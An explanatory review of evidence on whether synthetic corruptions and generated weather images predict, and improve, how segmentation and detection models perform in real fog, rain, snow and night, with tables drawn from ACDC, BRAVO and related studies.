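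Agnihotri and colleagues also tried a worst-case score, the Generalization Ability Measure (GAM), which is the lowest of a model's 15 corruption scores. A model that scores 60 on 14 corruptions and 20 on the last has a mean of 57 but a GAM of 20. GAM correlated slightly more strongly with the ACDC scores than the mean did, but with 26 models the difference could easily be chance. GAM and the mean correlated very strongly with each other, so Agnihotri and colleagues treat them as interchangeable.

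*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group in Mannheim, repeats the analysis. It describes the correlations in words, as strong for the mean and for snow but weak for fog and brightness. It refers readers to the first paper for details, so it isn't an independent confirmation. The benchmark also covers 61 object detectors, but only on synthetic corruptions, so it can't show whether the result holds for detection.

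Both papers conclude that "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images". A mean correlation of 0.759 is too weak to support that, and the first paper warns elsewhere that synthetic corruptions "are not universally reliable".

### How a high correlation can hide a wrong choice

A developer usually wants to know which of the best models to use. Here are the scores of five invented models:

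| Model | Synthetic score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 52 |
| B | 68 | 58 |
| C | 55 | 44 |
| D | 45 | 36 |
| E | 35 | 28 |

The correlation is 0.97, higher than any in the study. But a developer who relies on the synthetic scores would choose A, which scores 6 points lower than B in real weather. The correlation is high mainly because C, D and E, which no developer would choose anyway, do poorly on both tests.

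Results from the BRAVO challenge show the same effect in real models. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, list scores for seven models that the winning team compared, both on the challenge's Cityscapes images with added raindrops and on ACDC. The scores combine accuracy with the quality of the model's confidence:

| Model | Synthetic raindrops | ACDC |
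|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 large, small patches | 73.9 | 67.3 |
| DINOv2 large | 73.8 | 69.4 |
| DINOv2 giant | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| DINOv2 base | 73.0 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2 small | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| DeiT III small | 65.6 | 58.8 |
| DINOv2 giant with Mask2Former | 60.1 | 49.1 |

Across all seven models, the correlation between synthetic raindrop scores and ACDC scores is 0.99. Among the first five it is only 0.33, and the model that ranks first on raindrops ranks fourth on ACDC. These five score within a point of each other on raindrops, so the synthetic test can hardly separate them.

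The 0.759 correlation may have a similar explanation. Twelve of the 26 models are older convolutional networks and 14 have newer encoders. If the newer group does better on both tests, that alone produces a high correlation, even if the synthetic scores barely predict the real-weather ranking within each group. Agnihotri and colleagues plot the individual scores but don't list them, so readers can't easily check this.

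### Whether the clean score predicts just as well

Differences in models' clean scores, meaning their scores on unaltered Cityscapes images, could explain a correlation between synthetic and real-weather scores. Kamann and Rother (2019) found in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, using almost 400,000 corrupted images, that segmentation models that do better on clean images mostly do better on corrupted ones too. If they also do better in real weather, synthetic and real scores will correlate even when the corruption looks nothing like weather. Developers already measure clean scores, so a synthetic test is worth running only if it predicts real-weather scores better than the clean score does.

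Agnihotri and colleagues don't report scores on clean images. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, using 40 models trained on Cityscapes. They also made their own synthetic images with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. They trained it to generate a street scene from a Cityscapes label map, then added words such as "in fog" or "in night" to the prompt. Because the layout comes from the label map, the existing labels should still fit the new picture.

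The table shows how well different scores predicted the 40 models' scores on ACDC's real fog images:

| Score used as predictor | Correlation with real fog score |
|---|---|
| Images from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion | 0.89 |
| Physics-based fog | 0.82 |
| Clean Cityscapes images | 0.78 |
| Images from the standard Stable Diffusion | 0.77 |
| Fog from Common Corruptions | 0.70 |

Scores on the fog corruption predicted the models' real-weather ranking less well than scores on the clean images did. With 40 models, a gap of 0.08 could be chance, but there is no sign that the corruption improved the prediction. Loiseau and colleagues conclude that such corruptions are too unrealistic for assessing performance in real conditions, while Agnihotri and colleagues concluded the opposite. The physics-based fog did better, perhaps because it depends on the distance to each object. The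 standard Stable Diffusion images didn't beat the clean images either.

The 0.70 correlation is also twice the 0.349 that Agnihotri and colleagues measured for the fog corruption. Neither number is a fixed property of synthetic fog, because a correlation depends on the models as well as the images, and the two groups tested different models. Adding a few very weak models usually raises the correlation.

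A partial correlation would show what a synthetic test adds once the clean score is known:

partial correlation = (r_sr − r_sc × r_cr) / √((1 − r_sc²) × (1 − r_cr²))

Here r_sr is the correlation between synthetic and real scores, r_sc between synthetic and clean scores, and r_cr between clean and real scores. For fog, Loiseau and colleagues report an r_sr of 0.70 and an r_cr of 0.78, but they don't report r_sc. The partial correlation would be about zero if r_sc were 0.9, so the synthetic test would add nothing to the clean scores, but it would be 0.46 if r_sc were 0.6, which would make the test useful.

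The clean score is a much poorer predictor of real scores in snow and at night. Loiseau and colleagues report that their generated night images, with a correlation of 0.85, predicted real night scores more than twice as well as clean images did, so the correlation for clean images must be below 0.43. A synthetic test could therefore improve on the clean score in these conditions, which makes the 0.867 for synthetic snow the most promising of the five correlations. However, nobody has yet compared that snow corruption with the clean score on the same models.

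Clean scores can also fail badly for individual models. de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, a separate study with the same main title, give these mIoU scores for models trained on Cityscapes:

| Model | Clean Cityscapes | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 59.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.4 | 58.8 |
| BiT-ResNet50 | 76.4 | 47.5 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 63.2 |

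Segmenter scores almost the same as BiT-ResNet50 on clean images but almost 16 points higher on ACDC. It has the lowest clean score of the four models and the highest ACDC score. A useful synthetic test would have to reveal such differences, but de Jorge and colleagues didn't run the models on synthetic corruptions.

### Corruptions that predict weather they don't resemble

The frost corruption, which overlays a partly transparent photograph of frost on the image, predicted real fog scores better than the fog corruption did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost may affect a model much as fog does, which is possible, since both hide detail behind a pale layer. It could also be that frost mainly separates good models from bad ones, and that good models also do better in fog.

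The BRAVO results favour the second explanation. Vu and colleagues correlated the challenge entries' scores on different test sets. The first three rows below are altered Cityscapes images, and the last is real fog from ACDC, for comparison:

| Test set | Real fog | Real rain | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the lens | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Lens flare | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
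| Random backgrounds for road and pavement | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Real fog | – | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Models' scores on synthetic raindrops predicted their scores in real rain less well than they predicted scores in real fog or snow. Scores on synthetic lens flare and random backgrounds, which have nothing to do with rain, predicted real rain scores better than scores on raindrops did. How closely a corruption resembles the weather seems to matter little here, at least by day.

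These correlations can't be compared directly with the 0.759. The scores partly measure how good the models' confidence estimates are, so two test sets can agree because the same entries have good confidence estimates. Many entries are also variants from the same team, and some were trained on data beyond Cityscapes.

General quality can't be the whole explanation, though, because the fog corruption predicted real fog less well than frost did. This suggests that the fog corruption also tests something that real fog doesn't, perhaps how a model copes with a cloud texture that covers near and distant objects alike. Chance may also account for part of the difference.

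### Night has no counterpart among the 15

Agnihotri and colleagues paired real night with the brightness corruption, the closest match on the list. But the standard code for that corruption lightens images by adding a constant to every pixel's brightness, so the weak correlation of 0.270 is unsurprising.

Night performance was also the hardest to predict in the BRAVO table, even from scores on real fog images. A developer who cares about night therefore needs to test on night images, real or generated. Scores on the images generated by Loiseau and colleagues tracked scores on real images closely, with correlations of 0.85 for night, 0.86 for rain and 0.85 for snow. About 500 images were enough for a stable result.

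Loiseau and colleagues used no real recordings of bad weather to make these images. But Stable Diffusion's huge training set almost certainly included pictures of dark and snowy streets, so the method still relies on real images of such conditions. They recommend using it to filter out weak models before testing on real data. The correlations are large enough to support this use, which is more modest than replacing real recordings.

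*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* does include a low-light corruption, but only for the detectors, which it doesn't test on real night images.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

The 15 Common Corruptions weren't chosen for how well they predict real scores. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried to select corruptions for that purpose, in image classification. They worked in three steps:

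1. They took 40 corruptions and measured how far each pair overlaps. Two corruptions overlap if training a model on one also makes it more robust to the other.
2. They grouped corruptions with similar overlaps, which gave six categories. Most have an obvious theme, such as blur, lighting or colour.
3. They drew 1,000 random test sets of each type, varying how many categories were included and how many corruptions came from each. They then checked how well each set predicted the accuracy that 21 classifiers lost on five collections of real or hand-made images.

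The correlation was higher when a set covered more categories of corruption and drew evenly from them. Sets of six corruptions averaged 0.67 when they came from two categories and 0.72 when they came from all six. For sets of 12 corruptions from all six categories, the correlation fell from 0.74 for evenly divided sets to 0.68 for the most uneven ones. The best type of set, with three corruptions from each category, reached 0.75. Two existing sets, one of them Common Corruptions, reached 0.70 and 0.65.

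Laugros and colleagues partly avoided the problem of the clean score by correlating drops in accuracy instead of the scores themselves. But the gain from careful selection was small, and they measured it on the same five collections they had used to work out what makes a good set. None of the five is a weather collection, and they include sketches and artistic pictures, so the result may not carry over to fog.

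The point about balance could still apply to driving. Seven of the 15 Common Corruptions are types of noise or blur, which tend to overlap, so a plain average gives them almost half the weight. Laugros and colleagues say their method would be valuable for segmentation, but they didn't test it on that task.

### The size of the drop

How much synthetic rain lowers a model's score depends on the program that makes the images. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) compares segmentation scores on Cityscapes images with rain from several programs, on real rain from ACDC and on clear Cityscapes images. One program, PBR, lowered the scores far below those in real rain because its streaks are extreme and unrealistic. Two others, Cityscapes-Rain and TPSeNCE, left the scores close to those in clear weather. Models might still rank in the same order under all three. The real-rain scores are only a rough guide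 to the effect of rain, because ACDC also differs from Cityscapes in its streets and camera.

With Common Corruptions, the drop also depends on the severity level, which doesn't correspond to any physical quantity such as visibility in metres. Severity 3 is a sensible choice for ranking models because it is neither too easy nor too hard, but that doesn't make its drop likely to match the one on a foggy road.

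The severity of synthetic corruptions can be tied to real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, measured how real rain and snow change the appearance of photographs. It then required each severity level of its synthetic rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs. This rules out unrealistically mild or extreme images, but only by a few measures of appearance, and images that look similar can still lower a model's score by different amounts.

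### The weak points

Loiseau and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each class separately, using images from the standard Stable Diffusion. The table gives five of the 19 classes:

| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes (mIoU) | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Car | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Person | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Road | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
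| Rider | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Sky | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

These classes all have lower correlations than the overall score. The overall score averages out errors that differ from class to class, so it can look reliable even when the class scores are not. In fog, for example, the generated images are a poor guide to which model best recognises riders, who are among the most vulnerable road users.

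Some low values are harmless. Real rain hardly affects how well models recognise the sky (DeepLabv3+ scored 97), so models differ little and there is little to predict. Other low values may come from rare classes, whose scores vary a lot by chance.

Even a high correlation for one class wouldn't show that the errors have the same cause. *CrowdCC* compared 23 corruptions in pairs and found that the models' rankings correlated at 0.8 or higher in eight of the 253 pairs. The benchmark keeps both corruptions in each of these pairs because two corruptions can affect the same models for different reasons and so need different remedies.

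Neither Agnihotri and colleagues nor *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* compares the classes that models fail on under Common Corruptions with those they fail on in ACDC. Common Corruptions would probably miss at least one weakness, the failure to recognise the night sky, because none of its 15 corruptions turns the sky black.

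## Do gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real weather?

Most of the gain on synthetic corruptions disappears in real weather. Several training changes raised models' scores on corrupted images by 3 to 6 points, but typically raised scores in real rain, snow or darkness by a point or less. There are exceptions, though some were measured on very few images or started from very low scores.

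To test whether gains carry over, researchers change how they train one model and check whether an improvement on synthetic images also appears on real ones. This is a stricter test than a correlation across models, such as the 0.759 that Agnihotri and colleagues measured, which can arise simply because some models are better than others on all kinds of images. It is also closer to how developers use a benchmark, since they keep the changes that raise the score.

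If a change also raises the score in clear weather, the gain in bad weather may have nothing to do with robustness. Comparing gains across tests can also mislead, because the room for improvement differs. For example, a model that loses only 4 points in snow can't gain back 5.

### Training on repainted images

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues trained the detector Faster R-CNN on its usual images plus a copy of each one, repainted with the textures of a randomly chosen painting. The copies kept the original shapes, so that the detector would rely less on texture. The table gives the detector's strict AP. The last column gives the AP gained from adding the copies, as a share of the AP the ordinary detector had lost compared with clean or clear images.

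| Test images | Ordinary training | With repainted copies | Gain | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes with Common Corruptions | 12.2 | 17.2 | 5.0 | 21% |
| Cityscapes with dense synthetic fog | 18.7 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 42% |
| BDD100K, real rain | 27.6 | 28.0 | 0.4 | – |
| BDD100K, real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | 0.6 | 14% |
| BDD100K, real night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 1.0 | 12% |

The scores on clean Cityscapes images and on clear and daytime BDD100K images hardly changed, so the gains aren't a general improvement.

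Michaelis and colleagues conclude that performance on synthetic corruptions is connected to performance on natural ones, because the repainted copies helped in every case and helped more in harder conditions. They also point out that the rain in BDD100K is often mild. That explains the result for rain, where the detector had lost only 0.2 points and had almost nothing to regain. At night, the detector had lost 8.5 points and regained one, which mild rain doesn't explain.

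The synthetic gain is 5 to 12 times the real ones in points, but less than twice the gains in snow and at night as a share of the loss. So some of the benefit may well carry over, although gains of a point or less could also be chance.

The evidence for fog is weaker than Michaelis and colleagues suggest. They had no usable real fog images and instead used Foggy Cityscapes, a version of Cityscapes with computed fog, but they count this test among the real-world distortions.

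They also trained a detector only on repainted images. Its score on Common Corruptions rose from 12.2 to 14.7, but its scores fell to 21.0 in real rain, 18.7 in real snow and 16.8 at night. A developer who looked only at the corruption score would have chosen a detector that was 5 to 7 points worse in every real condition. The developer could have noticed the problem by testing in clear weather, where the score also fell by 7 points.

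### Training on synthetic fog

A more direct approach is to train on an imitation of the weather itself. For the ACDC paper, Sakaridis and colleagues tested several versions of the segmentation network RefineNet that other training images had already adapted to fog or night. The scores are mIoU on ACDC:

| Version | Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
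| SFSU | Foggy Cityscapes | 45.6 | 29.5 | 51.6 | 41.4 |
| CMAda | Synthetic fog and unlabelled real fog | 51.2 | 32.0 | 53.4 | 47.6 |
| DMAda | Real night images | 50.7 | 32.7 | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| GCMA | Cityscapes and Dark Zurich | 52.4 | 42.9 | 58.0 | 53.8 |

Training on synthetic fog alone lowered the score in real fog by 0.8 points. The version also trained on real fog from the Foggy Zurich dataset scored 4.8 points higher than the original.

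DMAda and GCMA learned from real images of night instead of fog, but did about as well in fog as CMAda, so a network may not need real fog images to improve in fog. Foggy Zurich, Dark Zurich and ACDC all show Swiss streets, so some of these networks may have gained from familiar surroundings or a familiar camera. The networks also differ in their training methods.

The ACDC paper reports these networks' scores on real fog but not on synthetic fog. SFSU presumably did improve on the kind of fog it trained on.

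### One change to six segmentation models

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both synthetic corruptions and real weather for the same models. Its method changes the first layers of a network early in training. It keeps the half of the filters whose output changes least when an image gets noisier and loses contrast, and replaces the rest with flipped or shuffled copies of the ones it kept.

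The table gives the change in mIoU, in points, for the six segmentation models that they tested on both kinds of image:

| Model | Clean Cityscapes | Common Corruptions | ACDC average | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | −0.7 | +3.0 | +0.1 | +0.8 | −2.3 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| PSPNet | −0.9 | +3.5 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +2.9 |
| Mask2Former | −2.0 | +6.3 | −0.2 | +1.0 | −1.8 | −1.5 | +1.4 |
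| CCNet | −0.9 | +4.0 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +5.2 | −5.4 | −2.9 |
| DANet | −0.3 | +4.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| GCNet | −0.3 | +3.5 | +3.8 | +3.8 | +5.1 | +0.5 | +5.9 |

Every model gained on synthetic corruptions, by 4.1 points on average. On ACDC's real images, the average gain was 0.9 points, or 0.3 without GCNet. Mask2Former had the largest gain on the synthetic images but lost slightly on the real ones.

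Compared with their clean Cityscapes scores, the models had lost about 43 points on the corrupted images and 37 on ACDC. They regained 9.5% of the loss on the corrupted images and 2.4% of the loss on ACDC, so differences in room for improvement can't explain the smaller gain on ACDC.

The results for single conditions are noisy. CCNet gained 5 points at night and lost 5 in rain, which is hard to explain except by chance. GCNet's gain may also be partly luck, since its ordinary version had the lowest ACDC score of the six by almost 3 points. Yang and colleagues don't state which images the models in the ACDC test were trained on, but night scores between 6 and 26 suggest that few or none were taken at night.

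A method can also improve the average over 15 corruptions without improving results on the ones that resemble weather. In tests on general photographs, Yang and colleagues' method lowered a ResNet-50 classifier's error score from 67.5 to 57.0 for Gaussian noise and from 80.7 to 54.7 for pixelation, but raised it by 2 to 4 points for snow, fog and brightness. This pattern isn't universal, since two other classifiers improved on Gaussian noise, snow, fog and brightness, though one got slightly worse on pixelation.

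The real-weather evidence for object detection is more limited. The paper reports gains of 1.6 points on rainy nights and 0.4 points in rain at dusk, but not the underlying scores. Its sample pictures of rainy nights can show that a detector found a car it had previously missed, but not how often this happens.

### Training on the corruptions that hurt most

Zheng, Clements and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*, altered the colour, brightness, sharpness and geometry of training images. They measured how strong each alteration had to be to lower the model's score, then chose training strengths from the range where the score fell fastest.

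Compared with the best available standard recipe for the segmentation network PSPNet, the method raised the score from 52.1 to 58.4 on the kinds of alteration used in training, from 31.5 to 32.6 on Common Corruptions, and from 25.8 to 26.3 on ACDC. The gain shrank as the test images became less like the training images. The score on clean Cityscapes images also rose by 2 points, so the half-point gain on ACDC may not reflect any improvement in handling weather.

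(The paper's tables disagree about which ACDC column is the mIoU. It must be the lower one, because a class's IoU can't exceed the share of its pixels that the model finds.)

Without the search for harmful strengths, the method scored 31.4 on Common Corruptions and 27.1 on ACDC. Adding the search raised the synthetic score by 1.2 points and lowered the real one by 0.8. Both differences are small, but a developer looking only at the synthetic score would have kept the search.

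### Images edited by text instruction

Image generators can produce more convincing weather than noise and blur can. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) used a model that edits photographs from written instructions, such as "Add dense fog to the image". They removed edited images in which objects had vanished, then trained detectors on a mix of clear and edited images.

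They ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the training and test images came from the CARLA simulator. In the second, the detectors trained on clear daytime BDD100K images and edited versions of them, and the test used 250 real ACDC images per condition. The table gives the change in mAP50 compared with training only on clear images:

| Detector | Test | Clear | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
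| Faster R-CNN | Simulated | −4.3 | +14.6 | +16.1 | +0.8 | – |
| Faster R-CNN | Real | +9.3 | +2.0 | +6.8 | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| YOLOv10, medium | Simulated | +1.4 | +9.8 | +12.1 | +5.5 | – |
| YOLOv10, medium | Real | −0.3 | +0.1 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| YOLOv10, nano | Simulated | −1.4 | +8.9 | +7.1 | +7.6 | – |
| YOLOv10, nano | Real | −1.1 | −2.1 | −1.0 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

Training on the edited images clearly helped in the simulator, but the two YOLO detectors gained nothing from it in real weather. Faster R-CNN gained almost 7 points at night, but its score in clear weather rose even more. The edited images probably improved it in general, or the version trained only on clear images had trained badly.

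With the edited images, Faster R-CNN's gap between clear and adverse conditions widened in all four adverse conditions, in fog from 20.6 to 27.9 points. These are Gurbindo and colleagues' own scores, although they write that the edited images narrowed the gap. The clear images come from BDD100K and the adverse ones from ACDC, so part of the gap, with or without the edited images, comes from the change of dataset.

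The simulated and real results also come from separately trained detectors, so the comparison tests whether a training method carries over. This is a slightly weaker test than evaluating a single detector on both simulated and real data.

### Gains that did carry over

The best evidence for transfer concerns rain. In *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), researchers fine-tuned models on clear images with synthetic rain added, then tested them on real rainy images from the nuScenes dataset. Detection scores rose by 14.9% and segmentation scores by 36.6%, while scores in clear weather stayed about the same. The detection test used 1,000 rainy images. The segmentation result is much less certain because its test used only 25 rainy images, which the researchers had to label themselves.

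*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a 3D detector trained on daytime nuScenes images scored 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night. Adding synthetic corruptions to its training raised the night score by 45.8%, to about 0.125. This recovered only 13% of the drop from day to night, much the same as the 12% that repainted images recovered on BDD100K.

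Gains on synthetic corruptions have also carried over to real images outside driving. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) compares several ways to make image classifiers more robust, including larger models and more varied training images. Every method that helped on Common Corruptions also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs. Blur is a favourable case because real and computed blur look much alike, whereas snow changes the objects in the scene as well as the image quality.

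### What synthetic weather leaves out

The most obvious explanation for the lost gains is that synthetic weather lacks effects that matter on a real road:

| Condition | On a real road | In synthetic versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Hides distant objects first; density varies from place to place | Common Corruptions covers near and far objects alike; Foggy Cityscapes uses distance, but its fog is uniform |
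| Snow | Covers the road, kerbs and parked cars | Common Corruptions adds falling snow but leaves the ground bare |
| Rain | Wet asphalt reflects lights and cars; tyres throw up spray; drops sit on the glass | Common Corruptions has no rain; physics-based rain has streaks and haze over a dry road |
| Night | Sensor noise and motion blur in low light; glare from headlights | Common Corruptions adds noise or blur to bright daytime images, one at a time |

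Hnewa and Radha chose not to test detectors on synthetic rain because, they say, current methods fail to capture effects such as reflections from wet pavement, mist, splashes and moving wipers.

*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of generating synthetic rain. Their physics-based program computes the path and brightness of each visible drop, and treats drops smaller than a pixel as a thin fog. By its formula, heavy rain of 50 mm an hour lets through 81% of the light from a car 50 m away. The program doesn't add wetness, reflections or clouds.

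The second method is a network that learned from real photographs to turn clear scenes into rainy ones. It makes the road look wet but sometimes adds false reflections, such as that of a pole that isn't there. Sixty-seven people rated the realism of the rain on a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.44 to the physics-based images, 0.68 to the translated ones and 0.77 to real photographs.

### Whether the omissions explain the lost gains

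For fog, the missing effect of distance can't be the whole explanation, because training on Foggy Cityscapes didn't help RefineNet in real fog even though the dataset's synthetic fog thickens with distance. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) reports that the Foggy Cityscapes images are fairly realistic by one measure, scoring 0.94 on a scale where real ACDC fog scores 1, but far from real images by a second measure.

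When Tremblay and colleagues added wetness as well as rain streaks to images, a detector's score fell further than with streaks alone, which suggests that wetness matters. But the image-translation network they used to add the wetness also blurs the whole image, which could have caused the extra drop.

Training results give little support to the idea that synthetic rain falls short because it lacks wet roads. Hnewa and Radha trained two detectors on images translated by a network that had learned from real rainy videos. In real rain, Faster R-CNN's score rose from 39.0 to 39.1 and YOLO's from 49.4 to 49.5. The physics-based rain brought the largest gains, though it included no wetness. The real nuScenes images show dark skies and drops on the lens but, according to Tremblay and colleagues, no visible falling rain. Models therefore improved after training on streaks that the test images didn't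 contain. They may have learned to handle partly hidden objects in general.

Hnewa and Radha also tried three programs that remove rain from an image before detection. All three made detection in real rain worse, lowering Faster R-CNN's score from 39.0 to between 34.3 and 37.8. Hnewa and Radha blame the synthetic rain used to develop the programs, but also note that the programs smooth away edges that detectors need. This smoothing could lower the scores even if the synthetic rain were perfect.

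Networks confuse road and sidewalk under real snow cover, and falling flakes alone can't teach them to tell the two apart. This is the argument for adding snow on the ground to training images, but none of these experiments added only that, so how much it contributes is unknown.

An omission from the synthetic training images explains failure more plausibly at night than in other conditions. Zheng and colleagues' network scored only 9.2 on ACDC's night images, while the same network trained with AutoAugment, a standard set of image alterations, scored 15.5. They suspect that their method darkened too few images, since it picked each type of alteration only once in 25 times. But darkening images doesn't reliably solve the problem. Gurbindo and colleagues prompted their image editor for "a lot of darkness", and both YOLO detectors still did about a point worse on real night images.
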